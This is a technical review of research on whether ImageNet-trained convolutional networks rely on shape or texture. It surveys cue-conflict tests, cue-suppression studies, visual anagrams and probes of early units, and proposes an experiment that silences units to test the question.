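In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and networks pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. The answer "cat" matches the shape, and "elephant" matches the texture.

They also tried simpler pictures, including black silhouettes and outlines from the Canny detector. Networks recognized these much less well than people did. But the networks had learned only from photographs, so they may have done worse because the pictures looked unfamiliar, not because they couldn't use shape. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs, which reduces this problem.

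Each cue-conflict image combines a picture of an object on a white background with a picture of a texture. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 objects and 48 textures, spread evenly over 16 categories, and kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Animal textures were typically close-ups of skin or fur, while bottle textures were pictures packed with bottles. Style transfer then adjusted the pixels of a new image until it had roughly the layout of the object picture and the Gram matrices of the texture picture. There are five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. The two categories are the same in 80 of these, which leaves 1,200 images with conflicting cues.

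Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right answer. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues mapped ImageNet's categories to the same 16. The score is

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. Suppose a network names the shape in 180 of the 1,200 images, the texture in 420, and something else in the other 600. Its shape bias is 180 / 600, or 30 percent. The 600 other answers don't affect the score.

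| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

InceptionV1 therefore classified by texture in more than two thirds of the counted cases, even though it has boundary units. These four designs date from 2012 to 2015, so the scores are a historical baseline and do not describe current models.

Geirhos and colleagues ran two control experiments. In one, they told people to ignore the shape and name the texture, and people mostly failed. In the other, they filled silhouettes with a texture instead of using style transfer. People still favored shape, but the networks favored texture less strongly. The size of the gap between people and networks therefore depends partly on how the images are made.

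The preference also depends on training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 percent, compared with 22 percent after training on the original photographs. The architecture therefore doesn't force a network to prefer texture. Networks may prefer it because texture is usually enough to classify ordinary photographs. BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 with very small receptive fields, support this explanation. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right ImageNet category among its top five answers 70 percent of the time. When it was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, that figure fell to 10 percent.

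### Preferring a cue and being able to use it

Shape bias measures only which cue determines a network's output when both are present, so a network can rely more on texture and still be good at using shape. Suppose the shape in a cue-conflict image contributes 2.5 to the total for "cat" and the texture contributes 3 to the total for "elephant", so the network outputs "elephant". Without the texture, "cat" has the highest total and the network classifies the animal correctly.

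Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the ratio also does not show how often a network recognizes either cue. A network that names the shape in 8 percent of images and the texture in 2 percent has a shape bias of 80 percent. So does a network that names them in 80 and 20 percent, although it recognizes each cue ten times as often. The score can even rise when a network gets no better at recognizing shape, if it gets worse at recognizing texture.

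The measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. If a network's top three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and the test doesn't include rabbits, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues measured this effect on a range of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. With all categories allowed, the networks named the shape in 4 percent of cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 21 percent. With only the test's categories allowed, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 16 percent with all categories allowed and 40 percent with only the test's categories. The networks favor texture either way, but much of the apparent strength of that preference depends on the scoring.

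Cue-conflict images are hard for people as well. Kim and colleagues had 88 people identify shapes and textures and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On these images, kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People may therefore favor shape partly because they can't recognize some of the textures.

An alternative test shows shapes and textures in separate images, using ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape and ten that they recognize mainly by texture. It scores each cue by how high the right category ranks among all the network's answers. Convolutional networks named the right category 46 percent of the time from shape and 63 percent from texture, so they can clearly use both cues. The gap is harder to interpret because the shape images and the texture images show different categories, such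 as clocks and strawberries.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise another problem with the original images. Style transfer applies the texture to both the object and the background, so a network that adds up local evidence over the whole picture receives much more evidence for the texture category. They also suspect that the icons people clicked on, which showed object outlines, encouraged people to answer by shape.

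Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested the effect of the background by removing the texture outside the object in cue-conflict images. Shape-bias scores, corrected for each network's accuracy on shape, rose consistently and substantially across 86 networks. For ordinary networks, removing the background texture raised the score about as much as training on repainted images did.

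The networks hadn't changed, so they can't have become better at representing shape. But removing the background also makes the object's outline clearer, so the rise in shape bias may not come only from the reduced texture. In either case, shape bias depends on the balance of shape and texture evidence in the picture as well as on the network.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue in ordinary photographs and measure the loss of accuracy, which avoids making cues compete. For example, a network whose accuracy falls from 95 to 76 percent retains 80 percent of its original accuracy. A large loss suggests that the network relied on the weakened cue.

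They used these changes to compare people with networks:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares, each about 75 pixels wide.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges.
- To remove color, they converted the picture to grayscale.

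The test set had 800 photographs from 16 categories. Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, again for a fifth of a second. This time they chose from a list of words instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". Burgert and colleagues tested twelve networks on the same pictures. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks retained.

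| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
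| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The main evidence against a texture bias is the difference between the second and third columns. ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80 percent of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28 percent when the small squares were shuffled. Shuffling preserves textures such as fur, so a network that needed only texture should have kept more of its accuracy. The same pattern held for 88 percent of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls, for which the network relied unusually little on local shape. When Burgert and colleagues weakened two cues at once, networks pretrained on ImageNet were most accurate with only shape left, less accurate with only texture, and had very low accuracy with only color.

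Newer training methods greatly reduced the dependence on local shape, and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, came closest to people. However, some of these methods train a network on pictures with missing or replaced patches, so it might handle shuffled squares better because they resemble its training pictures, not because it uses shape in a more human-like way. EfficientNet shows that a modern design and training don't guarantee the improvement.

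Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet, which could activate units that respond to edges or boundaries. To measure this effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the borders from a shuffled picture onto the original, leaving its contents in place. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 retained 54 percent of its accuracy with the borders alone and 7 percent with real shuffling. The borders therefore account for nearly half of the loss, though they also interrupt some real contours. For ConvNeXtV2 the figures were 91 and 35 percent, so most of its loss came from the new arrangement.

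A bigger difficulty is that the changes were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured how much fine detail (texture) and edge structure (shape) remained after each change. The bilateral filter left about 52 percent of the texture measure, while 6 × 6 shuffling left about 18 percent of the shape measure. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling because the shuffling removed more.

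### Making the losses comparable

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for this. Measures of texture and shape don't share a common scale, and neither directly measures how much harder an altered picture is to classify. For example, shifting a picture by five pixels sharply lowers the shape measures that Burgert and colleagues used, but the object stays as recognizable as before.

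Jiang and colleagues instead estimate how much information about the categories each change removes, without using the networks under test. They describe every picture by the strength of its detail at several scales in 21 regions. From the unaltered pictures, they find up to 15 combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories. They then describe the altered pictures by the same combinations and compute

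J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is the fraction of the measured separation, J, that a change removes. If J falls from 4 to 3, SDI is 0.25. One can then compare a change to texture with a change to shape at the same SDI.

Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and grid distortion to disrupt shape. Grid distortion bends the picture smoothly, so it avoids the false edges that shuffling creates. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of the ranking that Burgert and colleagues found.

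Matching the damage is an improvement, but it doesn't settle the question. Jiang and colleagues also changed how they disrupted shape. Bending a cat's outline leaves most of its pieces connected, whereas shuffling cuts them apart, so a network that relies on short contours might tolerate bending well. Blur also removes more than texture. In their own check, it reduced one of the two measures of shape to 57 percent of its original value, so some of the loss they attribute to texture could come from fine contours.

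SDI also depends on the hand-designed numbers chosen to describe the pictures, which may miss information that a network uses. Jiang and colleagues fitted the combinations to the same 800 unaltered pictures that serve as the reference. This probably makes the original categories look better separated than they are, and it may not affect blur and distortion equally. The evidence suggests that Burgert and colleagues' ranking depends on which changes one compares and how strong they are. A few months earlier, Kim and colleagues had made the related objection that the suppression method doesn't fully account for low-level texture.

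### The same parts in two arrangements

Doshi and colleagues measure a more specific ability, recognizing an object from how its parts are arranged. Their test uses visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

An image generator makes both pictures together, starting from noise and removing it in small steps. At each step it predicts what to remove to make the current arrangement look more like a wolf, and what to remove to make the rearranged version look more like an elephant. The procedure moves the second prediction back to the original arrangement, adds the two predictions and uses the sum to update the image. The finished pieces look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

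The test has 72 pairs of pictures showing nine kinds of animal. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly. A network that ignored the arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures, so it could classify half of the pictures correctly and still score zero. A network that guessed independently for each picture would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2 percent. The table compares some of the scores with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

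| Network | Configural Shape Score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 2.8% | 41.4% |
| BagNet-33 | 5.5% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% | – |
| ViT-B/16, trained on category labels | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1% | 84.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | 77.8% | – |

ResNet-50 got both animals right in only 12 of the 72 pairs. The best networks approached the human score. DINOv2 learned from pictures without labels, while SigLIP and EVA-CLIP learned from pictures paired with text. The supervised ViT-B/16 and SigLIP have almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs but very different scores on anagrams, so a transformer architecture isn't enough by itself for a high anagram score.

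A network probably could not pass the test using only the seams where different pieces meet in each arrangement. BagNets have receptive fields at most 33 pixels wide, which can cover a seam but not a whole animal, and they scored close to chance.

The test's pictures look like paintings, so a network could do badly partly because the style is unfamiliar. They also show only nine animals, and each network had to choose among those nine categories, a kind of restriction that Kim and colleagues criticize. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one, since a network can reach it only by using the arrangement.

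Three methods raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score: training on repainted photographs, training on images altered to fool the network, and keeping only the strongest responses in each layer. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and the anagram score was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the other. The anagram score better predicted how robust a network is to noise (a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias) and how much it uses the object instead of the background (0.76 compared with 0.32).

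### Local contours and whole objects

Much of the dispute arises because "shape" can mean either short contours, such as the edge of an ear, or the arrangement of ears, legs and tail that makes up a cat. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83 percent of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled large squares of the image, but only 28 percent when they shuffled small ones. The network seems to rely on contours and parts that span several dozen pixels, and much less on the correct layout of the whole object, which fits its low score on anagrams.

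The term "texture" is just as broad. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and explicitly allow it to contain small shapes. A picture packed with bottles is therefore a texture, but Burgert and colleagues count the bottles' outlines as local shape. A network that labels such a picture "bottle" because it detects the neck of one bottle would seem to rely on texture in one test and on local shape in the other.

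Geirhos and colleagues can therefore still claim that when texture conflicts with an object's overall shape, older networks trained on ImageNet usually follow the texture and people usually don't. The problems with their images and scoring affect the size of this difference but have not been shown to eliminate it. The networks may still be able to use shape, and the result doesn't show that they identify ordinary photographs mainly by texture.

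Burgert and colleagues can still claim that texture alone isn't enough for these networks. The basic ResNet-50 performed far worse on shuffled squares than on an intact picture with the same false borders, and this comparison doesn't depend on the strength of any texture filter. Jiang and colleagues' results put in doubt the stronger claim that the networks rely more on local shape than on texture. Resolving that doubt would require image changes that remove texture without blurring short contours and break up short contours without adding edges. No published method yet does both cleanly.

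## Whether the early units lead to shape or texture reliance

*Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) contrasts two views of how convolutional networks classify images. In one, early layers detect edges and corners, and later layers combine these into complex shapes. In the other, local texture is enough to classify a photograph, and networks base their decisions on it. The same early units may also contribute to both shape and texture recognition, with later layers and training data determining which prevails.

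### Three routes from early units to an answer

Texture units could produce texture-based answers directly. A fur unit responds wherever there is fur, so adding up its responses across a picture measures how much fur the picture contains, regardless of the fur's outline. The last layer can then count that amount as evidence for "dog". BagNets show that such a method can classify many images correctly using only small patches. The training photographs also encourage reliance on texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) point out that ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar shapes, which a network has to tell apart by texture. If this account is right, weakening the texture units should reduce texture-based answers without affecting shape-based answers.

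Boundary units could do the same for shape. In a photograph of a tabby cat, they should respond more to the cat's outline than to its stripes, its whiskers or folds in the sofa. Later units could then assemble the outline from input that contains far fewer irrelevant edges. The connections into boundary units fit this account, but researchers have published little about the connections out of them. If the account is right, weakening the boundary units should mainly reduce the number of shape-based answers the network gives.

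Alternatively, the boundary and texture units could both be useful for almost any visual task. ResNet-50 relied more on texture after training on ordinary photographs and more on shape after training on repainted ones. The early units might hardly differ between these two versions, while the later layers give more weight to surfaces in the first and to outlines in the second. If so, weakening either group of units should reduce both shape-based and texture-based answers.

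The wiring of InceptionV1 makes these routes hard to separate, because boundary units depend on texture signals. In the idealized high-low frequency detector with a total of 1.3, switching off the units for fine detail would leave 0.6, so a boundary unit would lose more than half of its evidence from this cue. Removing texture units could therefore make a network worse at recognizing shapes. Boundary units could also help a network recognize texture, since the "texture" in a cue-conflict image can consist of objects with outlines, such as bottles.

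### Decoding shape and texture from each layer

If a network relied on texture because its layers had lost shape information, no classifier could recover shape from those layers. Hermann and colleagues tested this with the cue-conflict images made by Geirhos and colleagues. They froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then trained two linear classifiers on a layer's responses, one to identify the shape category and the other the texture category. With 16 categories, chance accuracy was 6.25 percent.

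Shape was easy to recover. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifiers reached 77.9 percent accuracy for shape and 65.6 percent for texture. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, they reached 66.2 percent for shape and 80.9 percent for texture. Both networks themselves classified images by texture more often than by shape, with a shape bias of 37.5 percent for AlexNet and 25.9 percent for ResNet-50.

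AlexNet was the only network for which Hermann and colleagues decoded shape and texture from every layer. Shape was easier to decode than texture in all of its convolutional layers, although texture became easier to decode with depth. In the fully connected layers that follow, shape accuracy fell and texture accuracy rose. Shape accuracy also fell at the end of ResNet-50, where the network averages each unit's responses over all positions. This makes sense because averaging discards the layout. A lack of shape information in the early layers therefore doesn't explain AlexNet's texture preference, and part of that preference seems to arise in its last layers.

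The comparison between shape and texture within a layer is less reliable than the comparison between layers. Hermann and colleagues held out one object picture and one texture picture per category for testing, which left nine examples of each shape but only two of each texture for training. This probably made texture look harder to decode than it was.

High shape accuracy in an early layer also doesn't require boundary units. The linear classifier receives the responses at every position, so it can learn roughly where the edges of a bottle or a chair tend to be, and first-layer edge filters might be enough for that. Hermann and colleagues don't describe a comparison with an untrained network, so it's unclear how much of the early accuracy comes from learned units.

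### Shape and texture shares by stage

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of each layer represents shape and how much represents texture. They repainted each photograph of a single object in five textures and paired the results. A shape pair is the same photograph in two textures, and a texture pair is two photographs of objects from different categories in the same texture.

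For each unit, they calculated the correlation ρ between its responses to the two members of a pair, over many pairs. A unit that responds to outlines should respond similarly to both members of a shape pair, so its ρ for shape is high. If the unit's responses follow a Gaussian distribution, the correlation also sets a lower limit on the information that the two responses share:

shared information ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)

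Summing the correlations across all units gives the layer a shape score and a texture score. A third, "residual" score covers everything else and equals the number of units. A softmax then converts the three scores into shares of the layer that add up to 100 percent. These shares are relative scores, not counts of identified units. Because no correlation can exceed 1, neither shape nor texture can receive a larger share than the residual.

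The table gives the shares for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and for one trained on repainted photographs.

| Stage | Shape, ordinary training | Shape, repainted training | Texture, ordinary training | Texture, repainted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 40.2% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 14.8% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 17.7% | 37.9% | 34.7% |
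| 5 | 17.0% | 26.2% | 33.8% | 23.3% |

These two training methods produced shape biases of 22 and 81 percent, yet the shares in the first three stages are almost identical. Stage 3 has 28 × 28 positions, like the InceptionV1 layers that contain frequency detectors and boundary units. This is good evidence that reliance on shape or texture can change greatly without a large change in the overall balance of the early layers.

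Islam and colleagues also tested a network trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones. Its shape share was 17.7 percent in stage 4, the same as in the network trained only on repainted photographs, but only 18.4 percent in stage 5. The last stage seems to be the most sensitive to the training data.

In AlexNet the difference appears earlier, in the third convolutional layer, where the shape share is 20.6 percent with ordinary training and 23.9 percent with repainted training. The shares are close in the first layer (17.0 and 16.6 percent) and in the second (20.7 and 21.1 percent), where Entezari and Bair found their border units. How early the training data affects the shape share therefore depends on the network.

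The shares could be equal even if the units differ. The two images in a shape pair have the same outline in the same place, so a plain edge unit that responds to this outline counts toward shape just as a boundary unit would. Training on repainted images could therefore replace many edge units with boundary units without changing the shares.

Islam and colleagues measured outlines more directly by training a small readout on each frozen stage to separate objects from the background. They scored each readout by its IoU, averaged over objects and background. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 44.7 percent in stage 1, 52.7 in stage 2, 59.6 in stage 3 and about 71 in stages 4 and 5. Combining stages 2 to 5 raised the score to 77.3 percent, so the earlier stages contain details of the outline that the last stage lacks.

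Islam and colleagues call the amount of shape information in the early stages surprising. However, the same readout scored higher on the last stage of an untrained ResNet-50 (48.0 percent) than on stage 1 of the trained one. When the readout also had to classify each pixel, it scored 10.9 percent on stage 3 and 50.9 percent on stage 5. The early stages therefore provide pieces of outline, and later stages connect them with categories. The outline account predicts this, but the result is equally compatible with shared parts.

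### Training data and frozen layers

Hermann and colleagues also made ResNet-50 choose shape more often, without repainting any photographs. They distorted colors, blurred some training images and added noise to others. They also used larger crops, because standard training often shows only a small piece of the photograph, which can cut off most of the object's outline. With stronger distortions and longer training, shape bias rose from 19.5 to 62.2 percent, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6 to 71.1 percent.

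In this case the network did name the shape category more often, for 38.3 percent of cue-conflict images instead of 11.7 percent, and it named the texture category for 23.3 percent instead of 48.4 percent. Since the network's design stayed the same, the training images must have caused the change. They could still have done so by changing the early units, because blur and noise damage the fine detail that many early texture units respond to. Hermann and colleagues did not examine which layers of this network had changed.

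Another of their experiments suggests that shape bias depends on the convolutional layers, and not only on the final classifier. They took one AlexNet trained on category labels and another trained to predict how far an image had been rotated. They froze the convolutional layers of both and trained new final layers on ImageNet's categories. Shape bias was 29.8 percent with the convolutional layers trained on category labels and 47.0 percent with those trained on rotation.

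Both networks received the same kind of new final layers, so the frozen layers must account for the difference. But most of the difference came from a loss of texture recognition, with texture answers falling from 41.2 to 24.3 percent while shape answers rose only from 17.5 to 21.6 percent. The frozen layers included all five convolutional layers, so the experiment does not show whether the early ones were responsible.

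### Learning from edge-like event data

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used a ResNet-34 teacher trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so when it moves in front of a picture, edges produce a strong signal and uniform areas produce none. The teacher therefore learned from something close to edges.

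A second ResNet-34, the student, received the ordinary photographs. Its training rewarded correct labels and also rewarded output probabilities close to the teacher's, a method called distillation. The loss was

L = (1 − α) · (error on the labels) + α · T² · (difference from the teacher's probabilities)

with α = 0.2 and T = 3. The temperature T softens the probabilities so that categories other than the top one have more influence. Because of the factor T², the teacher's term has a coefficient of 1.8 and the label term one of 0.8, so the teacher's influence is larger than α suggests.

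The table compares this student with others of the same design. The last column is accuracy on a separate set of hand-drawn sketches.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 21.2% | 73.9% | 23.7% |
| Labels and event teacher | 37.5% | 69.7% | 28.1% |
| Event teacher only | 48.7% | 53.5% | 24.5% |
| Labels and a teacher trained on Canny edges | 27.0% | 71.1% | 27.9% |
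| Photographs altered to fool the network | 57.2% | 66.0% | 21.3% |

The event teacher increased shape bias and improved sketch recognition, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about four percentage points. A higher shape bias doesn't always come with better sketch recognition. The network trained on altered photographs had the highest shape bias in the table and the lowest accuracy on sketches, while the Canny teacher improved sketch recognition almost as much as the event teacher with a much smaller rise in shape bias.

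In an appendix, Kihara and colleagues sort the student's first-layer filters into three types by function. Some are smooth, single-color filters that span the whole patch and may register broad lighting. Others are split between two nearly opposite colors, and the rest are Gabor-like edge filters. The last two types closely resemble the usual first-layer units of InceptionV1. Kihara and colleagues argue that the filters respond less to fine texture and more to object edges, but they assigned these functions by looking at the filters and did not test what each type contributes.

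Their measurements give little evidence that the first layer causes the increase in shape bias. The correlation between neighboring weights in a filter, a measure of smoothness, was 0.391 with labels only and 0.398 with labels and the event teacher, even though adding the teacher raised shape bias by about 16 percentage points. The correlation rose clearly only in the student trained without labels, where it reached 0.575. Kihara and colleagues therefore describe the mechanism as distributed across the network.

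A later part of the same appendix reports that the structure changed mainly in the first group of blocks after the first convolution. There, the best-matching filters of the two event-taught students had an average similarity of 0.161, compared with 0.135 to 0.144 for the other pairs of networks. These differences are small, and the measure assumes that the previous layer's units are in the same order in both networks, which training does not guarantee. Even a reliable difference would show only that the early layers changed along with shape bias, because Kihara and colleagues did not test whether restoring the old early layers or switching off units would return shape bias to its former level.

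### Interventions in the early layers

Changing only an early layer gives better evidence about causes. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, did this with a pretrained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. They froze all its convolutional weights and increased the dilation of max pooling from 1 to 2, so that the pooling window takes every other output instead of adjacent ones. The standard ResNeXt-50 has only one max-pooling layer, directly after the first convolution. They then trained a new final layer on each of six small datasets, listed here from least to most texture by their own measure.

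| Dataset | Accuracy, dilation 1 | Accuracy, dilation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% |

Sawada and colleagues describe this as a way to induce shape bias, and they claim in their abstract that it consistently improves results on shape-dominant data. But accuracy rose on only two of the four datasets they count as shape-dominant, and it fell on sketches, which contain the least texture. They never measured shape bias on cue-conflict images. The clearest effect is a loss of accuracy on textures and dogs.

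A dilation of 2 would be expected to lose some texture information because it doubles the spacing between pooled outputs. For stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, ordinary pooling places these outputs a quarter of a period apart, which keeps the summed response of a filter and its negative from falling to zero. With the dilation, the outputs are half a period apart, so their totals are A cos φ and −A cos φ. The sum is then 2A|cos φ|, which falls to zero twice per period. The response would again depend on the position of the stripes, but a texture unit needs a response that doesn't. This is a deduction for one stripe width, and wider stripes could benefit from the wider spacing.

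The later layers were also frozen, so they could not adapt to the altered input. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, on which the network was pretrained, so its features may have been particularly well tuned to these images, leaving more performance to lose. The early change clearly affected texture-rich images most, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was due to the loss of texture units or to a general disturbance.

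In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 with a penalty whenever any of its first three convolutions responded differently to its normal input and a blurred copy of that input. This should discourage units that need fine detail. With the penalty, accuracy on small photographs of ten categories fell from 84.8 to 84.2 percent. Averaged over 19 kinds of image damage, accuracy rose from 68.3 to 68.6 percent, with a gain of about two points on blurred images and a loss of about two on noisy ones. Despite the paper's title, they did not measure shape bias, so the results don't show whether the penalty increased it.

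In tests by Doshi and colleagues, one method that raised shape bias was keeping only the strongest responses in each layer. This might suppress many weak responses to texture while preserving strong responses to contours. But because the method acts on every layer, the result doesn't show that early units caused the increase in shape bias.

### Why a unit's presence does not show its use

A unit can respond reliably to boundaries and still have no influence on the network's answer. Suppose a boundary unit responds with 4 to the outline of a cat with elephant skin, and the later layers add this response to the totals for "cat" and "elephant" with a weight of 0.5 each. Both totals rise by 2 and the answer stays the same. With weights of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.1 for "elephant", the unit would favor "cat" by 1.6. The unit's influence depends on this difference between the competing categories, which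 neither its response nor a successful decoder measures.

The path from mixed3b to the output also passes through many rectifications, so this difference can change from one image to another. A boundary unit may help the network recognize a cat on a plain sofa but contribute nothing when the cat is in long grass, because the later units that receive its signal stay below threshold.

Removing units comes closer to measuring whether a network uses them, but it needs a control. Islam and colleagues ranked the 2,048 units in the last stage of ResNet-50 by how specific they were to shape or texture, set the top 300 of one kind to zero and ran the readout that assigns each pixel a category. Its score fell from 50.9 to 38.0 percent without the shape units and to 37.6 percent without the texture units. Removing 300 residual units lowered it to 40.0 percent. Most of the loss would therefore have followed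 from removing almost any 300 units, so it is not strong evidence that the readout depends on the shape or texture units in particular.

They ran the same test on a network trained on repainted photographs and concluded that this network depends more on its shape units. That comparison is doubtful because the scores before removal match a one-layer readout for the ordinary network and a three-layer readout for the other. The test also examined the last stage and pixel labeling, so it doesn't show whether early boundary or texture units affect the choice between a cat's shape and an elephant's skin.

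### Silencing the boundary or texture family

A direct experiment would silence either the early boundary units or the early texture units in a trained classifier and measure how its classifications change. InceptionV1 is the natural choice because researchers have already sorted its units. Both families should come from mixed3b, because units in the same layer don't feed each other. Silencing the texture units there would leave the boundary units intact, whereas silencing texture units in the earlier layer conv2d2 would also weaken the boundary units.

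Setting a unit to zero can push later layers outside their normal range if the unit is usually active. Replacing its response with its average over many photographs is gentler, because this removes the information the unit carries about each image but keeps the usual level of input to later layers. The experimenter should try both methods and should not retrain the network afterward, since training could adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the missing units.

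The control would be many random sets of mixed3b units, each with the same number of units, the same division between branches, and similar average activity and outgoing weights. Matching the branches matters because many boundary units share the 5×5 branch with the curve units. A random set drawn from the whole layer would contain fewer units from that branch, so the comparison would partly measure the effect of damaging the branch.

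The experimenter should count shape and texture answers separately. The table shows invented results for the earlier example network, which has a shape bias of 30 percent.

| Units silenced | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 420 | 30% |
| Typical random set | 162 | 378 | 30% |
| Boundary units, if they mainly serve shape | 108 | 378 | 22% |
| Boundary units, if they serve both | 108 | 252 | 30% |

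In the last row, the network has lost 40 percent of its shape answers and 40 percent of its texture answers, so its shape bias is unchanged. Judging by that ratio alone, someone would conclude that boundary units have no effect. Silencing the texture units would need the same comparison. If they feed texture-based recognition directly, texture answers should fall well below their level when random sets are silenced, while shape answers should stay near theirs or rise.

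Cue-suppression tests would check the result on ordinary photographs. If boundary units mainly help the network recognize shape, silencing them should reduce performance more when a filter has smoothed away the texture, because the network then has little besides shape to use, and less when shuffling has already broken up the outlines. Each loss must again exceed the loss from silencing the random sets on the same pictures.

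A weak effect would be harder to interpret than a strong one, because other units may carry the same information. Gorton found components spread across branches, which suggests that some do. Silencing a whole boundary component from a sparse autoencoder would then help, as would silencing increasing numbers of boundary units to see whether the loss suddenly grows.

Silencing the early units would show whether they contribute to shape or texture reliance, but not whether the later layers determine it. To test that, one could freeze the early layers of an ordinary ResNet-50 and retrain only the later ones on repainted photographs. If shape bias rose to nearly 81 percent, the ordinary early units would be sufficient for a network that relies on shape. If it stopped far below that, the early layers would have to change as well. Freezing the early layers of a network trained on repainted photographs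 and retraining its later layers on ordinary ones would show whether early units can keep a network relying on shape when texture becomes useful again.
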